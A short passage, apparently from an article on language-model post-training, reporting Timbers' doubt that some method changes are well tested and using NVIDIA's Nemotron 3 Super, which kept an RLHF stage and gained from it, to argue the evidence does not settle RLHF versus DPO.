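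Timbers suspects that some of these changes owe more to fashion than to careful testing. His example is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, whose developers kept a traditional RLHF stage after several rounds of reinforcement learning on other tasks and saw large gains from it. RLHF was evidently still useful there, but the gains alone don't show whether DPO would have helped less.
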